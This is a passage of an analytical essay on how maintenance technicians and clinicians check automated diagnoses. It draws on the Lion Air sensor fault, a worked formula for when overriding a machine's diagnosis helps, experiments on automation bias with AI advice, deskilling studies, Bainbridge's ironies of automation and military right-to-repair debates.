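| October 28, Jakarta | Speed and altitude readings disagree; pressure warning for the control feel system | Flushed air-data equipment and cleaned a connector | Passed |

During the second visit to Manado, the fault isolation manual also called for a wiring check. The engineer skipped it because of rain and the risk of lightning. The next morning, the pilots asked for more work on the problem, and the engineer suggested that Denpasar would be a better place to do it.

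In Denpasar the tests passed again, but the fault had returned too often, so the engineer ended this series of resets by grounding the aircraft and ordering a new sensor. Overriding the passed tests was a good decision, because the removed sensor did have an intermittent fault.

The replacement sensor was more dangerous than the one it replaced. It had come off another Boeing 737 in 2017, and the repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had replaced its worn vane, the part that turns with the airflow. The shop calibrated and tested the sensor with an instrument that the maintenance manual did not list, though a local FAA office had accepted it as equivalent. In the wrong mode, this instrument subtracted a fixed angle from every reading, which could produce an error of almost any size. This could have caused the sensor's calibration error and hidden it from the shop's tests.

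The installation test in Denpasar was the next chance to find the error. The recommended test fixture was not available, so the engineer used an approved alternative, moving the vane to its upper, middle and lower positions and comparing the readings on a computer with the permitted values. The engineer did not record the readings. The engineer later gave investigators photographs, but one showed a time before the new sensor had arrived and others showed a different aircraft.

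FlightGlobal reported that Boeing and US investigators tried the alternative test on a sensor they had deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees. The readings were clearly outside the limits, and the inquiry concluded that the test should also have revealed a 21-degree error. Because there is no record of the engineer's test, it is unclear whether the engineer skipped it, did it incorrectly or misread the result.

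The aircraft's computer reported "No Current Faults" after the installation. A sensor that reads 21 degrees too high can still send a normal electrical signal, which is probably why the check missed the error. The old sensor had produced missing readings and fault messages, but the new one's readings looked valid, and other systems acted on them.

On the flight from Denpasar to Jakarta that evening, the pilots had trouble controlling the aircraft's pitch, but they logged only the disagreement between instruments and the pressure warning. The engineer in Jakarta worked on those symptoms, and the tests passed. The accident summary *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* notes that the log entry was incomplete and the fault therefore remained.

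Comparing the sensors on the two sides of the aircraft would have exposed the error. At one point on the accident flight, the flight recorder showed 18 degrees on the left and minus 3 on the right. An engineer who compared the recorded values after the previous flight would probably have seen a similar gap, even without knowing how the sensor worked. But airlines don't normally examine recorder data after every flight, and the log entry gave the engineer little reason to do so. A full account from the pilots could have kept the aircraft on the ground long enough for somebody to check the data. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), investigators concluded that the airline should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier fault.

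The aircraft's design made the sensor error so dangerous. A system called MCAS relied on that one sensor and automatically pushed the nose down when the sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The accident summary attributes the loss of control to this design and adds that Boeing had installed MCAS without recognizing its potential implications. A better installation test would probably have prevented this crash, but another faulty sensor could still have triggered MCAS.

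## Why the person doing the repair does not catch the error

In experiments, even trained professionals often accept wrong advice when the evidence against it is in front of them. The engineer in Denpasar was right to replace a sensor that had just passed its test, but that case doesn't mean technicians should overrule their equipment more often, because people who reject wrong diagnoses also reject some right ones.

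### What an override has to achieve

Suppose that a machine's diagnosis is right with probability a. People override a share x of its right diagnoses and a share y of its wrong ones. When they override a wrong diagnosis, their replacement is correct with probability r. When they override a right one, the replacement is always wrong. The share of correct final diagnoses is then a(1 − x) + (1 − a)yr. Without overrides it would be a, so overriding helps only if

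y/x > a / ((1 − a)r)

If the machine is right 95 percent of the time and half of people's replacements are correct, the ratio must exceed 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 38. That is a very demanding standard. Take 1,000 diagnoses, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and a technician who seems to have excellent judgment:

- The technician overrides 30 of the 50 wrong diagnoses (60 percent), and 15 of the replacements are correct.
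- The technician also overrides 19 of the 950 right diagnoses (2 percent), and all of those replacements are wrong.
- The ratio is 60 / 2 = 30, and the number of correct diagnoses falls from 950 to 946.

Even a technician who spotted every wrong diagnosis would do more harm than good by rejecting over 2.6 percent of the right ones.

An executor who cannot tell right diagnoses from wrong ones overrides both equally often, so the ratio is 1. If this person overrides one diagnosis in ten, accuracy falls from 95 to about 86 percent. If r is one half, these overrides leave accuracy unchanged only when the machine is right a third of the time. The F-15 radar's built-in test was right about that often, so its crews could ignore it with little loss of accuracy.

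The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but they are seldom equally serious. If both the old and new sensors in Denpasar had been sound, the replacement would have cost the airline little more than a spare part. When missing a fault is much worse than removing a part needlessly, a lower ratio is good enough.

### Experiments before language models

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of medical studies in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26 percent more likely.

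Early work on aircraft inspection found a similar problem. Ockerman and Pritchett (1998), in *Preliminary investigation of wearable computers for task guidance in aircraft inspection*, compared two versions of a voice-activated wearable computer with the usual preflight check of a light aircraft. Their initial results showed that inspectors over-relied on the computer, even though they could have checked its list by looking at the aircraft. A follow-up, *Improving performance on procedural tasks through presentation of locational procedure context*, attributed "blind adherence" to small screens that hid the rest of the procedure.

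*Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024) reports finding no earlier published study of technicians who repair equipment with a diagnostic system. The researchers built a model of a machine tool's sensor circuit with four faulty components and asked 45 people, most of them students with no relevant experience, to repair it. One group of 15 used a simulated AI system that listed the probability that each component was faulty, another used a fault tree, and the third had no aid.

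Participants could test each component with a multimeter before replacing it. The AI group replaced seven healthy components, the fault-tree group three and the unaided group nine, differences small enough to be due to chance. Following the AI system's ranking would have led each participant to test four healthy components, or 60 across the group, so participants rejected most of its wrong suggestions. The experiment was small and used a simple circuit, but it suggests that even novices can resist a wrong diagnosis if they have an independent test, which flight-line technicians usually lack.

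Radiologists did much worse in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023. It tested how AI suggestions affect the BI-RADS category, the standard category a radiologist assigns to a mammogram. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The suggested category was right for the first 10, to establish the system's credibility, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

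| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that measured only overall accuracy with a good system would hardly notice the value of experience. All the radiologists could have checked the suggestion, because they had the mammogram in front of them. The AI system was simulated and was wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages don't apply directly to practice.

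An AI that fails to flag a cancer can also mislead radiologists into missing it, which is an error of omission. In another mammography study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI had wrongly indicated no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

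### When language models give doctors wrong advice

Language models explain their advice in fluent, confident prose, which might make people more likely to believe it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Recent trials do show how often doctors follow a model's wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

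The physicians with the altered advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. Since only half of their cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. They had conventional reference sources and about 12 minutes for each case, so they could have checked the advice. They did not have to look at the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent chose to. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

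Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied mistakes that a model had made by itself. In their study, 46 physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer and source passages from CORA, a system built on Llama-4 Scout, and could change their original answer. They could check CORA's answer against their own knowledge and the passages but were instructed not to use other sources, so any new evidence they saw had been selected by CORA.

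Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with CORA's help. But the study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The physicians' departures from its answers can be split in two:

- When CORA was right, the physicians still ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 decisions (10 percent).
- When CORA was wrong, they ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions (34 percent).

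The doctors were about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but to do better than CORA alone, they would have had to be more than seven times as likely (644 / 92). Although they were qualified and working in their own field, their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. The comparison somewhat favors CORA, because the study used only questions for which the system had judged its sources sufficient.

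In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (65 percent) and abandoned it in 17. When they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions, but when they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so something else about the questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that the physicians did check and the passages misled them.

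In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), physicians also often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. The 101 US physicians each handled six written cases that called for a specialist's advice: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. Their plans were better with AI than without it, but still scored below those of leading models working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the model's.

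In the Wu trial, physicians could question the model further, and in two of their cases they could also use other sources. But those who used the chat exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it, and sending more messages did not predict a better score. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems alone, omissions caused more than 80 percent of potentially severe errors. Omissions are particularly hard for an executor to notice because a technician can at least look at the unit that a diagnosis names, but has nothing to look at when an instruction is missing.

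### How false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

False alarms have the opposite effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI security auditors that reviews earlier research on automation, notes that false alarms often cause "disuse", in which people stop relying on a system that could help them.

In the earlier example of 100,000 flights, a built-in test raised 1,094 alarms, of which only 95 were real. Technicians soon learn that most alarms are false. If they respond by investigating one alarm in ten at random, they avoid 985 investigations but leave about 85 real faults on the aircraft. Investigating every alarm would take about 12 investigations for each real fault found. That is usually worthwhile for safety-critical equipment, but technicians who keep finding nothing have little reason to think so.

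Crews can learn to distrust even a good system, such as the F-16 radar's built-in test. A real fault that disappears on the ground looks exactly like a false alarm to a technician. Flight-line technicians made repairs for only about half of the reported faults, so crews could easily have concluded that half of the alarms were false, when the true share was at most 5 percent.

How quickly this distrust develops is less clear. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans, but they did not find this in their own experiment. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the other half. The two groups did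 not differ meaningfully in how they judged the next seven. Three mistakes may be too few to create distrust, since F-15 and F-35 crews dealt with false alarms for months or years.

This kind of distrust doesn't help technicians tell wrong diagnoses from correct ones. In the formula, it raises both x and y. If engineers later fix a poor test, crews who keep their old habits will reject many correct diagnoses.

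### Why following the machine is easier

A reliable machine gives people little practice at catching its mistakes. If a technician handles five diagnoses a week and 99 percent are right, they get a wrong one about every 20 weeks. Checking the others carefully would turn up no errors, so it feels like wasted effort. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors.

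Most experiments cannot measure this effect well because their error rates are so high. The advice was wrong in half of the altered-advice group's cases in the Pakistani trial, for 30 percent of the later mammograms and in 12.5 percent of CORA's answers. Participants had many more chances to become suspicious than the user of a 99-percent-accurate system, so the experiments may understate how readily people accept rare errors. But participants also knew that their carelessness would not harm any patient, which may have made them more compliant than they would be at work.

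Time pressure should make the person less likely to catch the error, because checking the diagnosis takes longer than replacing a part, but the evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. The experts could check the estimate by looking at the image, though counting every cell would have been slow. They had limited time for half of the images.

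In 7 percent of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. These switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts relied more on the AI overall. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation between two estimates made weeks apart. The 7 percent cannot be compared directly with the 35 percent of right answers that physicians abandoned in the CORA study, because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Measured that way, the CORA figure would be 2.3 percent.

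Time pressure had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment by the same group, summarized in *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI self-diagnosis. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's own mistaken one, the agreement reinforced the mistake, but less so when time was short. A technician with more time may therefore not always check better.

Rejecting a diagnosis also takes more work than accepting it. A technician who accepts it can copy the test number into the record, while one who rejects it has to explain why and may have to delay the aircraft or answer for the result. Beck and colleagues tested a milder version of this burden. Half of their workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them. The workers who had to make corrections accepted more wrong figures.

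The extra step also made workers reject fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent, compared with 66). This fits the override calculation. Paperwork discourages both good and bad overrides, so it does the most harm when technicians are good judges of the diagnosis and can improve accuracy when they are mostly guessing.

The same experiment suggests that people miss more errors when they do not understand what they are checking. The workers had the source table and the rules on the screen. By comparing numbers, they could find errors such as swapped digits, of which they caught 82 percent, and figures taken from the wrong year or category, of which they caught about 77 percent. When they had to understand the accounting rules to see the error, they caught only 31 percent.

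In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but workers needed specialist knowledge to see why, and 79 percent of them rejected it. They were more likely to reject this correct figure than a wrong one that took understanding to spot. The comparison involves very few tables, but it suggests that an executor's overrides may be worse than random, because a correct diagnosis can look odd to someone who doesn't understand the system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

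### Experience, warnings and answering first

Experience reduces over-reliance in several studies. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased answers removed much of the benefit.

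*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the same pattern. Nine studies showed automation bias and four did not. All four that did not had tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the others had paid online workers to judge unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey takes this as a sign that much of the reported bias comes from participants with no reason to be careful. That may be partly true, but the radiologists and dermatologists were also experts on familiar tasks, and they still followed a good deal of wrong advice.

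The medical results probably overstate how much experience would protect an aircraft technician who only carries out repairs. A radiologist with 20 years of practice has learned to read mammograms and can therefore judge the evidence behind a suggestion. A technician who has spent 20 years replacing radar units can do it quickly and safely, and may know which fault codes tend to come back. That knowledge is useful, but it doesn't enable the technician to interpret the radar's signals. Even people who once had that ability can lose it if they seldom use it.

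Warnings and general training have less support. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including its weaknesses, and still followed wrong advice. Every participant had the training, so it may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets were less likely to switch to an AI system's wrong answer but just as reluctant to accept a right one. That is a real improvement by the override formula, because y rose while x did not. But the cadets differed from the public in many other ways, so their training may not be the reason.

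Warning people that the machine makes mistakes will not improve accuracy if it only makes them more suspicious in general. Beck and colleagues found that workers with a negative view of AI were more accurate than those with a favorable one. But four of the seven figures used to score the workers were wrong, so a worker could have been right 57 percent of the time by rejecting every figure without looking, compared with 43 percent by accepting them all. With a system that is right 95 percent of the time, the same suspicion would probably lower accuracy.

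Another approach is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. A person who has already committed to an answer will notice if the machine disagrees, but the disagreement doesn't show who is right. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, and the physicians still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

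Their data also show why deferring can be reasonable after a disagreement. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these (78 percent). A physician with no further evidence should therefore have switched to CORA's answer every time, even though this meant losing the 48 correct first answers. To keep some of those 48 without losing a greater number of CORA's correct answers, the physician needed a way to recognize when CORA was wrong.

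Technicians on the flight line would gain less from answering first. Many could not name the faulty unit without the built-in test, so their first answer would be a guess. If that guess disagreed with a machine that is right 95 percent of the time, the machine's answer would still almost certainly be the better choice.

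## How people lose the understanding needed to check

Many flight-line technicians cannot name a faulty unit without the built-in test, for different reasons. Some lost the skill through lack of practice, while others never learned it. The manufacturer may have withheld the drawings and data needed to reason about the equipment, or the equipment may be too complex for any one person to understand. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, practice can restore a faded skill, but it doesn't help someone who has never been allowed to see the wiring diagram.

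### Less practice and harder cases

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), sets out the classic argument about lost practice, mainly for people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These include handling abnormal situations, which takes the most skill. Operators used to build that skill through the routine work that the machine now does.

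According to Bainbridge, people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it only by acting on it and finding out whether they were right. They would mostly forget classroom theory taught without practical exercises.

Suppose that an air base has 20 technicians and 1,000 faults a year:

- If technicians diagnose every fault by hand, each of them gets 50 a year, many of them easy.
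- If built-in test correctly diagnoses 900, each technician gets 5, most of them hard.
- If it correctly diagnoses 980, each technician gets 1.

As the machine improves, people get less practice and face harder cases. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Instead of sharing the 100 remaining faults among all 20 technicians, the base could give them to two specialists, who would again see 50 each, but the other 18 would then get no practice.

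Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to supervise a computer that had replaced them because it made better decisions. It is hard to see how people whose judgment is too poor to make a decision could judge well enough to approve one. Bainbridge called this supervision "an impossible task" and thought people could at most judge whether the computer's decisions seemed acceptable overall. Bainbridge added that people who merely carry out a computer's instructions get no practice in being "intelligent".

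Some of this argument applies less to maintenance. Bainbridge was largely concerned with operators who must take over a running process, sometimes within minutes, without having followed it. A technician with a parked aircraft can read the manual or call someone. But the point about long-term knowledge still applies, because when a fault isn't in the manual, the manual doesn't help much if the technician has forgotten how to diagnose it.

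Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or else training them on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies for solving problems. Organizations often train people to follow instructions instead, then rely on them to work out problems the instructions don't cover.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

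A Polish study of 19 doctors at four clinics, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), tested whether doctors perform worse without AI once they are used to working with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

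| | Before AI | After AI, unaided | After AI, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' sex and age.

These doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within a few months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the AI. If so, the study measured a change in attention more than a loss of knowledge, and attention might recover faster.

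The AI may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of clinics that did not adopt the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations per period of roughly three months rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they do most of the inspection.

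The patients also differed. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate. But that group was also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, which should have lowered the rate. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest.

The results with AI assistance give another reason for doubt. In an earlier randomized trial, the same AI system raised detection by about a fifth. An increase of that size would bring the old unaided rate to 34 percent and the new unaided rate to about 27 percent. The assisted examinations reached 25.3 percent, which is much closer to the second figure, so something seems to have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. The cause could be the patients or the workload, though it could also be that doctors paid less attention in both cases.

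Budzyń and colleagues instead take the same figures as a warning about trials that compare AI-assisted with unaided examinations. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, these trials will exaggerate its benefit, because the unaided results will already have declined.

The detection rate also fell unevenly. It dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 men, and the men's drop was small enough to be due to chance. The rate fell most at the two clinics where it had initially been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

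The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in unaided examinations before and after AI (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). But these rates are based on only about 49 growths in the first period and 41 in the second, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

Budzyń and colleagues also cite experiments in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was looking for growths, and found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. The experiments support the attention explanation, but they measured how doctors behave when they have or expect help, not whether they permanently lose skill. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to periods with and without AI would be much more convincing.

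### New staff who never learn

A person who has lost a skill can refresh it, but Bainbridge worried more about the next generation of operators. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the early 1980s. These plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

An organization may take years to notice that its staff are losing the ability to diagnose faults themselves. If a tenth of its technicians leave each year and their replacements have only worked with automatic diagnosis, the share of staff who have diagnosed faults by hand will fall to about 59 percent after five years, 35 percent after 10, and 12 percent after 20. For most of the first decade, someone on the shift can probably still solve the hard cases, so the diagnostic system will look better than it is.

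The Polish study cannot show whether this happens in medicine, because all its doctors had trained before the AI arrived. The mammography experiment in the previous section showed why experience is valuable, but not that AI stops people from gaining it. A trainee who commits to a diagnosis, sees the AI's answer and then learns the correct one might even improve faster than a trainee who works alone.

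Flight-line technicians seldom find out whether a diagnosis was right, because the workshop tests the unit they removed and may never tell them the result. Removing the automatic diagnosis would give them more practice, but they would have trouble learning from their mistakes without the test results.

Training can also be poor for reasons unrelated to automation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2023 that a lack of technical data and training was affecting F-35 maintenance on the flight line. *GAO issues scathing report on Lockheed Martin's F-35 debacle*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, adds that much of the training "relied on PowerPoint slides". According to the article, the armed forces could not prepare maintainers better because Lockheed Martin treated much of the necessary information as proprietary.

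### Data that the manufacturer keeps

When the US Department of Defense buys a weapon, it usually also buys some rights to the contractor's technical data. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that these rights determine how the department can use and share the data, and that it needs them to maintain its equipment. GAO found that weapon program staff did not always plan properly for the rights they would need, and that the department struggled to fully review the data it received. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that none of the five programs GAO examined fully met the department's policy on planning for these rights.

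Part of the problem comes from how the department bought its weapons. *Who Controls the Wrench*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes acquisition rules that encouraged the department to rely on contractors for long-term support. The manufacturer then often controlled the data needed for repairs. The armed services must take over management of F-35 support by October 2027, but GAO found in 2023 that the department had not yet identified the technical data it would need for the role it wanted.

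Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports examples that General Bradford Gering, the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer, gave a Senate committee. A control panel in an amphibious vehicle costs about $3,000 to replace and takes about eight months to repair through a contractor. With access to an original part, a trained Marine could repair it in about four hours. Marines also designed their own antenna mast, which takes 10 hours to build and costs $10, presumably for materials alone. The manufacturer's version can cost more than $5,600 and take over seven months to arrive.

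Both examples are about repairs, which require different data from checking a diagnosis. A drawing of the mast lets a Marine make another one, but a technician judging whether a fault code is plausible would need the test's limits, the wiring diagrams and the list of faults the designers considered. Task & Purpose, a military news site, notes that troops use technical data for diagnosis as well as repair, but the political debate has been mostly about cost and delay.

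Opponents of a change in the law say that data rights are not the main obstacle. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* cites a GAO study of Army combat vehicles in which a lack of parts was the largest problem, accounting for 70 percent of the Bradley's readiness shortfalls. More parts would help keep vehicles running, but they wouldn't help a crew decide whether a diagnosis is right. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued that the government already gets limited rights even when a contractor has paid for all the development. But those rights cover only data that the contractor has to deliver, so they don't help the government if the contract never called for the diagnostic logic.

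### The state of right-to-repair law

In an April 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to propose contract changes where intellectual property limits prevented it from doing maintenance. POGO, a watchdog group that supports a right to repair, welcomed the memo but wanted it extended to the other services. Both chambers of Congress then included right-to-repair provisions in their versions of the fiscal 2026 defense bill. Negotiators removed most of them from the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA*.

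The armed services committees tried again in June 2026. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) reports that the House committee's version would give the department "government purpose rights" by default. The department could then use technical data and software for government work and share them with other contractors. A company that wanted tighter limits would have to show why it needed them. The Senate committee's version sets the same default for noncommercial products, according to Defense Daily, but it applies to data "delivered under a contract", so it would have the same gap as the existing limited rights.

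Mike Rogers, the House committee's chairman, warned that many companies would rather protect their intellectual property than work with the department. Representative Pat Harrigan, one of the amendment's sponsors, replied that the amendment exempted commercial items and did not seize patents or trade secrets. The full House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate voted against taking up its own, and by mid-September the two chambers were about to begin negotiating, POGO reported. Members were still fighting over other parts of the bill in mid-November, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026), so the new default was not yet law.

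### When only the manufacturer can judge

Even with full access to the data, the customer would not immediately know how to use it. Simpson and Sheppard considered the manufacturer the only party qualified to examine a disputed alarm on a new system. But the manufacturer also has a great deal to lose, so no one has both the knowledge and the independence to examine the alarm.

The manufacturer has a lot of discretion because experts disagree about which "cannot duplicate" results are false alarms. A company whose payment depended on the false-alarm rate would prefer a narrow definition of a false alarm. But its engineers could also make honest mistakes. If they didn't think of a fault when they designed the test, they may not think of it when they investigate the alarm.

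As customers gain experience with a system, they can depend less on its developer, but only if the system stays the same for long enough. Each major update can make part of it unfamiliar again. If the developer replaces an AI model every few months, people outside the company may never have enough time to become qualified to examine it.

A customer can start earlier by having its own engineers follow development and keeping the raw test data as well as the verdicts. But it can lose this access, as happened when F-35 program staff lost their connection to Lockheed Martin's failure database.

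### Too complex for one person

Simpson and Sheppard also described how faults became harder to find. Around 1930, they wrote, failures were obvious because parts fell off or things stopped working. As systems grew, technicians could not always tell whether something was wrong, though they could still locate most failures fairly easily. Later, individual parts became much more reliable, but the most complex systems still failed often because they had so many parts.

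Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, each of which fails once in a million hours. The system then fails about once every 1,000 hours. If engineers make the parts ten times as reliable but use 10,000 of them, the system fails just as often. But a technician now has ten times as many places to look, and each particular failure is ten times rarer, so the technician is much less likely to have seen it before.

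More data and training can't fully solve this problem, because nobody can keep 10,000 parts and all their interactions in mind. A team can do better by dividing up the work. For instance, investigators found the cracked solder in AirAsia 8501's rudder travel limiter, which line technicians had failed to find in a year. But when different people understand different parts, a team can also miss how those parts interact. Boeing's experience with MCAS suggests that even the manufacturer may not be fully qualified to judge its own system.

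### Expertise that moved

Flight-line technicians never had a full understanding to lose. In 1976, Duren was already proposing to teach them only what each box does and how it connects to the others. The armed forces have long sent problems that the flight line could not solve to workshops and depots. On this view, the expertise moved to people who see enough hard cases to stay good at them, like the two specialists in the air base example.

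Airlines such as Malaysia AirAsia, which has specialists in recurring faults, also offer some support for this view. Commercial flying became much safer during the decades when built-in test spread. Better engines, warning systems and pilot training all contributed, so the safety record cannot show that the loss of diagnostic skill on the flight line was harmless. It does show that an industry can be very safe even if most of the people who carry out its repairs cannot judge the diagnosis.

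Experts elsewhere are useful only if people can reach them in time. F-35 crews sometimes waited nearly a month for an answer. Gering worried that Marines would have to keep their equipment working in a war zone, where a contractor may be months away.

People on site also need some freedom and knowledge to adapt. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few procedures or automated systems would work without it. The F-35 crews who built their own tracking system are a good example of such adaptation, but they could build it because they understood what the records were for, which is easier to learn than how a radar works.

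Expertise that has moved out of the workshop can still be lost. If the workshop, the depot and the manufacturer's engineers all come to rely on the same AI system, no one will get practice diagnosing the hard cases anymore. An organization that depends on distant experts therefore needs to know whether those experts still diagnose faults themselves.

### What an overseer needs to know

Somebody has to know what the equipment should do when it is working, but an overseer doesn't need to know how the circuits work, how to repair them, or how the machine reached its diagnosis. Bainbridge likewise argued that operators cannot monitor a complex process unless they know how it should behave. In the Lion Air case, knowing that the left and right sensors should agree would have been enough.

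Whoever designs a check also has to know the conditions in which the fault appeared, and which sensors, limits and instruments the check shares with the original diagnosis. Without a rough idea of how common real faults are and how serious each kind of mistake is, they cannot decide how many healthy units are worth removing to catch one bad one.

The executor doesn't need this knowledge, and no single person needs all of it. But if only the manufacturer has it, the customer cannot design an independent check.

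## Checks that work without understanding the system

A person who cannot follow an AI's reasoning can still check its diagnosis. A technician can measure the suspect part another way, or wait to see whether the repair holds. The organization can look for patterns across many repairs and test the AI on cases with known answers.

### Testing the unit before removal

A wrong diagnosis wastes the least work if the technician catches it before removing the unit. To check, the technician measures the suspect part with an instrument that shares no sensor, power supply or pass/fail limit with the built-in test. If the part also fails this test, the diagnosis is probably right.

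A pass is harder to interpret. Suppose that built-in test blames 1,000 units, of which 800 are faulty, and that 70 percent of the faulty units and 5 percent of the healthy ones fail the second test:

- 560 faulty units and 10 healthy ones fail.
- 240 faulty units and 190 healthy ones pass.

If technicians remove only the units that fail, false removals drop from 200 to 10, but 240 faulty units stay on their aircraft.

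Airbus (2022) described how this can go wrong. On several successive flights, the crew of an A320 saw a warning about one of the computers that control the aircraft's pitch. The fault never appeared in ground checks, so maintenance staff reset the computer each time and released the aircraft. Then a second computer developed the same fault, and the aircraft lost most of its automatic flight protections, though the crew landed safely.

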